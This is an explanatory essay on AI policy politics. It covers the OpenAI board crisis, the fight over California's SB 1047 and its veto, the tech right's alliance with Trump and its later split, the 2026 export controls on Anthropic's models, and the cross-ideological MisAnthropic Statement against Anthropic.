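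The accelerationists were partly right, because some directors did put the mission above the company's survival. But nothing in the testimony supports the idea of an EA plot to infiltrate OpenAI. Sutskever, who had wanted Altman out for a year, was a co-founder of the company and strongly opposed handing it to Anthropic. The accelerationists were also guessing, since almost none of this was public when they posted.

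### Why the OpenAI board gave in

The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away. The staff letter made this believable, and Microsoft's offer made the letter believable by giving Altman's supporters somewhere to go. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had worried employees would leave en masse and had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival or joining Google or Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said.

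Employees also had money at stake. Investors valued OpenAI at as much as $90 billion, and staff were about to get the chance to sell some of their equity in a planned share sale. A collapse would have wiped out much of that equity's value. Money may not have been everyone's motive. Sutskever says he wasn't worried about his own equity and signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. But 95% of the workforce probably wouldn't have signed so quickly if signing had been against their financial interests.

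X probably sped up the revolt. Each heart an employee posted showed the others that one more colleague was on Altman's side, which made it less risky to join in. Platformer argued that Altman coordinated his posts with allies at the company, and that the posts made him look like "a deposed elected official" about to return to power. The directors barely explained why they had fired him, so his supporters' version had little competition. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

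They had other ways to organise, however. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". A weekend of phone calls and internal messages could plausibly have produced the same outcome without X. It seems much less likely that the board would have given in to angry investors on X if the staff had been willing to stay and Microsoft had accepted the decision.

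The settlement also fell well short of what the posters asked for. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* reports that Altman's team first wanted every director to resign. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman stayed off the board, and the new directors had to commission an independent investigation. The settlement didn't include Sacks's plan to abolish the nonprofit.

### What SB 1047 required

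Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, or that a developer had fine-tuned (trained further) at a cost of more than $10 million. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), the final version required developers of these models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass deaths from a weapon of mass destruction or more than $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They had to write and follow a safety plan, publish a redacted copy, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut down any copies of the model that they still controlled. The bill also protected whistleblowers. Startups and academics who trained cheaper models had no duties under it.

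The state senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reports that "online vitriol exploded" after the vote. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) describes a summer of quarrels and snarky memes, in which Garry Tan dismissed a list of the bill's EA-linked supporters with "EA just doing EA things". Wiener compared the fight to the gang war in *West Side Story* and said he hadn't appreciated "how toxic the division is".

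a16z treated X as a way to lobby. In June its partner Anjney Midha gave founders three instructions: read the bill, phone their representative in the state assembly, and post on places like Twitter, because many legislators pay attention to what people write there (Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, is an edited version of the conversation).

### The claim that developers could go to jail

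One of the most alarming claims about SB 1047 grew out of a real clause. Early versions required developers to certify their compliance with the safety rules under penalty of perjury, a felony in California, so someone could in principle go to jail under the bill. From the New World's *Block SB 1047* cited a state senate committee's estimate that the wider perjury rule would cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars in extra incarceration.

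The introduction to Midha's interview, published on 19 June, was fairly accurate in saying that a developer could be jailed for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the regulator. But later in the interview, Midha complained that developers would be liable when other people misused their models, and then said that no rational founder would "risk jail time or financial ruin" to advance AI. A reader could easily conclude that developers might be jailed for that misuse.

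In a letter against SB 1047, Y Combinator told two committee chairs in the state assembly that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The letter became public within days. About 140 AI startups signed it, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*.

On 1 July, Wiener (2024) called this "categorically false" and a scare tactic in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so it doesn't include an honest mistake, a wrong prediction about a model, or any harm the model later causes.

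Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August, conceding that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. The firm then made the better argument that company officers would have to swear to things nobody can state precisely, such as the "nature and magnitude" of the harms a model might reasonably cause. Officers might fear prosecution for leaving out some remote disaster, and their lawyers would tell them to list every risk imaginable, which would make the certificates useless. This is a reasonable worry about how a vague duty affects honest people, but it falls far short of showing that anyone could be jailed for failing to foresee misuse.

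Brookings sided with Wiener on the law. A conviction would require proof that the developer knew the statement was false, and prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and win them even less often. Its analysis also acknowledged that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause. The analysis appeared on 27 September, after the legislature's August amendments had replaced the perjury penalty with ordinary civil liability for lying to the government.

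The claim was false, but Brookings says that lawmakers changed the bill partly to accommodate opposition caused by such misconceptions. It is hard to say how much of this was due to X, because the claim also spread by letter, podcast and a campaign website. The claim can't have been a good reason to veto the final bill, which no longer contained the clause.

### The stronger objections

One of the more serious criticisms of the bill was that it made companies liable in a field without agreed standards. *California’s proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that even leading researchers disagree about how to protect a model against misuse, so developers couldn't know what would count as compliance. a16z added that auditors would have no common benchmarks, and that fines could reach 10% of the cost of a model's computing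 power for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

Wiener answered that anyone harmed by an AI model can already sue its developer, and that the large labs had already promised to do safety tests. a16z disputed the first point, because contracts between software companies and their users usually rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses. But the catastrophes the bill covers would mostly hurt people who have no contract with the developer. The bill's "reasonable care" standard is vague, as any such standard is, but courts have applied reasonable care to other industries for centuries.

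Open models were a harder case. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that the shutdown rule would devastate open-source AI, since developers can't switch off a model that other people have downloaded. Brookings, which otherwise criticizes the bill's opponents harshly, thought the text was unclear when she wrote this, and the August amendments then limited the rule to models the developer controls. But people can strip the safeguards from an open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might well decide that releasing a dangerous one was unreasonable. Supporters would say the bill was meant to work this way, but it gave people who think open models are essential to research and competition a good reason to oppose the bill. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, liked the aim of making developers accountable but noted that public bodies and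 groups of researchers train large models too.

The last objection was that a single state shouldn't regulate a national industry. a16z argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened commerce between states. It also argued that developers could escape the bill by leaving California. The two arguments are hard to reconcile, because a law that is easy to escape can't burden everyone else much. Wiener read the bill as covering any developer doing business in the state. National rules would have been tidier, but Congress had mostly given up on AI legislation until after the 2024 elections, so without a state law there would be no law for the time being.

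### Who caused the veto?

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, didn't believe this reason. In a post on Astral Codex Ten, he pointed out that opponents had warned against regulating small developers too much, and he doubted that anyone wanted to reject the bill for regulating them too little. He overstates this slightly. Newsom also asked whether cost and computing power were the right basis for regulation, which is close to what Midha had argued in June. But many people with no connection to a16z thought so too, so the resemblance doesn't show where Newsom got the idea.

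Alexander thinks a16z's campaign got most of the attention on Twitter, but that the firm was only one of several major opponents and perhaps not the most politically influential. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. So did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, a fellow Democrat who represents San Francisco. Alexander mainly suspects the investor Ron Conway, a close ally of Newsom's, of swaying him. When Newsom faced a recall election in 2021, Conway helped organise the technology industry behind him and gave $200,000 to the campaign. Conway apparently lobbied against SB 1047, and Alexander suspects that Newsom felt he owed Conway a favour. Alexander's sources were anonymous supporters of the bill, and he has no direct evidence of what persuaded Newsom.

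a16z had other routes to the governor. *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of the campaign by Garrison Lovely and a co-author, reports that the firm hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. It also describes how arguments moved up through more respectable people. Li's article and a letter from several members of Congress both contained errors about the bill. Pelosi cited both when she came out against it, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members in its own letter. a16z had invested in Li's startup, which her article didn't mention, though this doesn't prove that she got her views from the firm. The citations show how an objection could reach Newsom with the backing of people much more respected than those posting on X.

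The best evidence that Tech Twitter didn't decide the fate of SB 1047 is that its campaign against the bill achieved little with legislators or the public. After three months of campaigning, the assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the senate by 29 to 9. Opposition had grown since May, but the margins were still wide. In a poll with neutral wording agreed by both sides, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. Even Elon Musk, who owns X, had endorsed it. The opponents only needed to persuade Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and several of them could contact him directly.

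Investors didn't seem to think the veto had rescued the industry, either. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law the day before, so if it threatened to devastate AI companies, the veto should have raised their share prices by about a third of the expected damage. Alexander found that Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the overall market. Large companies' share prices are an imperfect guide to how the bill would have affected startups, although Nvidia sells chips to many of them.

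In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

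## What did the tech right gain from its alliance with Trump, and why did it split?

On 16 July 2024, while a16z was fighting SB 1047 in California, its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, explained on their podcast why they were backing Donald Trump. Elon Musk had endorsed Trump three days earlier, and went on to spend more than $250 million on the election. All three belonged to the tech right, the founders and investors who moved to the political right between about 2020 and 2024. The alliance won them several of the policies they wanted, but less than two years later the government they had helped elect forced an American AI company to withdraw its best models.

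### Why Andreessen and Horowitz backed Trump

Eleven days before the endorsement, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) wrote in *The Little Tech Agenda* that bad government policy was the biggest threat to "Little Tech", their name for startups. They blamed regulatory capture, as Andreessen had in 2023. They promised to support any politician who helps startups and oppose any who doesn't, regardless of party or positions on other issues. Trump's views on trade and immigration therefore wouldn't count against him.

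On the podcast, they said they had met Joe Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, but had tried and failed to meet Biden. Gary Gensler, the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which was suing cryptocurrency companies, hadn't agreed to see them after at least half a dozen requests. Horowitz had even asked a former office mate of Gensler's to help.

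Horowitz said White House officials were sure that only a few companies could build big AI models and that startups wouldn't matter. He joked that they had apparently never heard of distillation, in which a developer trains a small, cheap model on the outputs of a large one. He also compared regulating AI because of a future sentient model to banning the first cars because somebody might one day build one that went 500 miles an hour.

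In December 2024, after the election, Andreessen said on the journalist Bari Weiss's podcast that officials had told him the government would control AI through two or three big companies, and that he shouldn't bother funding AI startups. This was a stronger claim than Horowitz's because it described a plan rather than a prediction. Such a plan would be a much better reason to change parties, but the evidence for it is Andreessen's memory of private meetings.

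In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that Andreessen and Horowitz wanted access and power, and that policy wasn't their real complaint. Trump had hosted them for a three-hour dinner at his New Jersey golf club, and Horowitz mentioned that Ivanka Trump and her children had just been at his house. Masnick also notes that Andreessen sat on Meta's board, which fits poorly with championing small companies.

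His claim that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner looks wrong, at least for AI. In the exchange Masnick quotes, Andreessen says only that they "confirmed" Trump's promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump had been making that promise since December 2023.

The access theory explains why Andreessen and Horowitz spent so much of the podcast on who would meet them, but other explanations also fit. Horowitz called a16z the largest investor in blockchain companies, so Gensler's lawsuits threatened the firm's investments. Andreessen had also been writing against AI regulation for a year. An investor can sincerely believe a policy is good for the country and also stand to gain from it, and what the two men said on the podcast isn't enough to distinguish these motives.

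### How much of the industry did they speak for?

In 2017, the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein surveyed more than 600 founders and leaders of technology companies. Most were Democrats. They supported redistribution, free trade and immigration, and were liberal on social issues. Unlike other Democrats, they disliked regulation, especially of how companies treat their workers.

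The survey is too old to show how many founders had moved right by 2024. But it suggests that a founder could object to Biden's AI policy without having changed many of his views, since hostility to regulation was already common when the industry voted Democratic. Such a founder would disagree with Trump most on trade and immigration.

Within weeks of the a16z endorsement in 2024, more than a hundred other investors, including Vinod Khosla and Reid Hoffman, had signed VCs for Kamala, a pledge to support the Democratic candidate. Neither a pledge nor a podcast is a representative sample of the industry. The loudest accounts on X probably reflected its dislike of regulation fairly well, but its party politics much less well.

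### What the alliance won

In December 2024, Trump chose David Sacks as his adviser, or "czar", on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan as a senior policy adviser on AI. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Krishnan then helped shape the administration's AI action plan, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026).

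Cryptocurrency investors did at least as well. Gensler left when Trump took office, the SEC soon dropped its case against the exchange Coinbase, and in July 2025 Trump signed a law that gave dollar-backed digital coins a legal framework. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, accuses Sacks, who had extensive investments in AI and crypto, of steering AI policy to the industry's benefit. But he and his firm had sold more than $200 million of crypto-related holdings, according to a White House ethics memo, though a career technology investor may still favour the industry after selling such investments.

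The alliance had less success against state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In August, a16z and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections). It had more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who opposed strict AI rules. Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway also backed it.

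Trump tried again in December 2025, when he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the tech right had to rely on lawsuits rather than a statute for the policy on which it had spent the most.

### Immigration, tariffs and Trump's base

The quarrels began before Trump took office. In December 2024, the far-right activist Laura Loomer and others attacked Krishnan's appointment on X because he supported skilled immigration. Musk defended H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign engineers, and Trump sided with him. Nine months later, Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications.

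Tariffs divided the tech right itself. On 2 April 2025 Trump announced taxes on imports from nearly every country, and share prices fell sharply. Startups that build hardware faced higher costs, and several companies postponed going public, one of the main ways venture investors get their money back. Musk called Trump's trade adviser Peter Navarro "dumber than a sack of bricks" on X, and members of the private group chats fell out over the tariffs. Trump suspended most of the tariffs for 90 days on 9 April after a sell-off in government bonds, which explains the decision better than anything investors posted.

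Many of Trump's supporters also distrusted AI. Steve Bannon, his former strategist, campaigned against the ban on state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, said she would have voted against the bill if she had known the ban was in it, and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop it. Their reasons included children's safety, lost jobs and the right of states to govern themselves. Few of these opponents had anything to do with EA, so it is hard to blame the Senate vote on "doomers".

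The tech right had money and advisers in the White House, but Bannon's audience was much closer to the voters Republican senators needed, and the tech right couldn't make up for that by posting on X.

### June 2026

In June 2026 the administration began to control AI models more directly than Biden had. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to the analysis, the result is a licensing system in practice.

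Trump had hinted at this two years earlier over dinner with Horowitz, who recalled him saying that "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win", because a world in which China won would be very bad. Horowitz approved, and took the remark as an argument for letting companies build. But a president who finds AI frightening and also sees it as a contest between nations has two reasons to want control over it. Horowitz had also said that the government should regulate "when things start happening that do need regulation", and an official could have defended the June controls in almost the same words.

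Critics blamed the tech right for its own defeat. 404 Media called Trump a "decel president" and wrote that effective accelerationists had "methodically" shot off their own toes. Masnick saw the controls as proof that Andreessen and Horowitz had never backed a policy.

In posts collected in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026), Verdon worried that Anthropic was accumulating power and would use regulatory capture to impose safety requirements on everyone else. He also accused it of being behind Jensen Huang's ousting at the chipmaker Nvidia, a claim no public evidence supports. In 2025, Sacks had similarly blamed Anthropic for state regulation.

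The events of June 2026 are an awkward example of regulatory capture by Anthropic, because the company lost its two best products for 19 days. A rule could still hurt a big company now and protect it later, if smaller competitors find a licensing system harder to get through. Showing this would require evidence about who gets approval and how long it takes. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

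By then Sacks and Krishnan had stepped down from their White House jobs on AI. Krishnan announced on 6 June, before the export controls, that he would leave at the end of the month. Reuters' *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026) notes that he gave no reason, and that Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies. Krishnan planned to start an outside institution working on AI policy. Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, coordinated the departments on AI for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*.

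On 4 October, Trump gave the job of AI czar, which he had created for a venture capitalist, to Jay Clayton, who was already the director of national intelligence. Clayton would also lead a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI, Duster (2026) reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*.

The label "decel president" is too simple, because in September Trump called fears of a superintelligence that threatens human existence a hoax and promised not to allow a slowdown (CBS News, *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*). Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*, read his promise of a new czar as an attempt to repair the industry's bad publicity. Trump seems to want fast AI development and the power to stop a particular company when he chooses. That gives the tech right much of the speed it asked for but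 very little of the freedom from government it expected.

### Is e/acc dead?

By April 2026, some people who had watched e/acc rise were saying that the movement was mostly dead and that hardly anyone on X mentioned it. They attributed this to AI becoming ordinary. In 2023, an e/acc tag marked its owner as someone who had seen the future early, but it lost that appeal once everyone used AI and many people worried about their jobs. A rival explanation was that e/acc had faded because Trump had given it the unregulated industry it wanted.

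The June controls count against the second explanation. If success had made the movement unnecessary, the return of government control should have given its supporters a reason to revive it. The following months show more clearly that Verdon still had an audience. Reporters covered his posts, and the people organising a campaign against Anthropic that autumn thought his name would be useful.

He signed as the founder and chief executive of Extropic, his hardware company, with "Beff Jezos" in brackets and no mention of e/acc. So the obituaries were probably right that the tag was no longer widely used in profiles, although nobody appears to have counted. They were wrong if they meant that accelerationists had stopped mattering in arguments about AI, since even the movement's opponents wanted its founder on their side.

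### The MisAnthropic Statement

The campaign began on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic in three sentences of racing to build the technology it warns about. In *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, Frank (2026) counted about 430 signatures by the next evening, and the organisers had more than 1,000 by 24 November.

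Verdon signed alongside Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Other signatories include the philosopher Émile Torres, one of accelerationism's best-known critics; George Hotz, a programmer who founded two technology companies; and Joe Allen, who has covered AI for Bannon's show. The published list of prominent signatories doesn't include Andreessen or Sacks.

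The technology in question is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) collects evidence that Anthropic is pursuing it. The company disclosed in its share sale filing that its model Claude writes more than 90% of its own code, and the evaluator METR found that AI had nearly doubled the speed of development there. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement should be "pursued very carefully, if at all". Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic had also dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

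Given these facts, there is a real tension between Anthropic's warnings and its conduct. But its strategy isn't necessarily wrong, because a company can believe both that a technology is dangerous and that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone less careful. The signatories reject that defence for different reasons, all of which are compatible with the wording of what they signed.

| What the statement says | How Tegmark and Soares can read it | How Verdon can read it |
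|---|---|---|
| Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could "concentrate power and escape human control" | The warning is true, so the race is reckless | The company wants the concentrated power for itself |
| It has "weakened its safety pledges" | It has dropped protections that people need | Its talk of safety was marketing |
| It has "lobbied for self-serving regulation" | It has lobbied for rules that are too weak | It has lobbied for rules that shut out competitors |
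| It is "not a safe AI company" | Its models could cause a catastrophe | Its power is the danger |

The first sentence cleverly reports Anthropic's warning without endorsing it. Someone who thinks runaway AI is a fantasy can still sign because they think the company is being hypocritical.

The phrase "self-serving regulation" hides the biggest disagreement because it covers two opposing complaints about Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety complains that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and the Future of Life Institute adds that the company wouldn't back SB 1047 until lawmakers had removed key provisions. Verdon fears that Anthropic will get safety rules passed and use them to bind its rivals. Regulators should do less if he is right and more if the safety groups are.

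Dellinger thought the statement was so vague that almost anyone could sign it. But Nathan Lambert, who advocates open AI models, didn't sign because he found the text too strong, though he agreed that Anthropic seeks power. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that numerous safety groups privately agreed with the statement but feared losing relationships or funding. If so, the list of signatories understates support among safety groups, though outsiders can't verify this. Hendrycks also said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

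A shared opponent also held the tech right and Trump's base together in 2024, until they had to set policy on visas, trade and AI. The MisAnthropic coalition doesn't have to govern, so it can put off such decisions, but some of its members already have policies in mind. Soares wants governments to agree to stop the development of superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's chief executive, wants Anthropic to halt its work on recursive self-improvement and push for laws requiring its competitors to do the same. Verdon says he is afraid of exactly this kind of law, one that Anthropic lobbied for and that binds every other developer.
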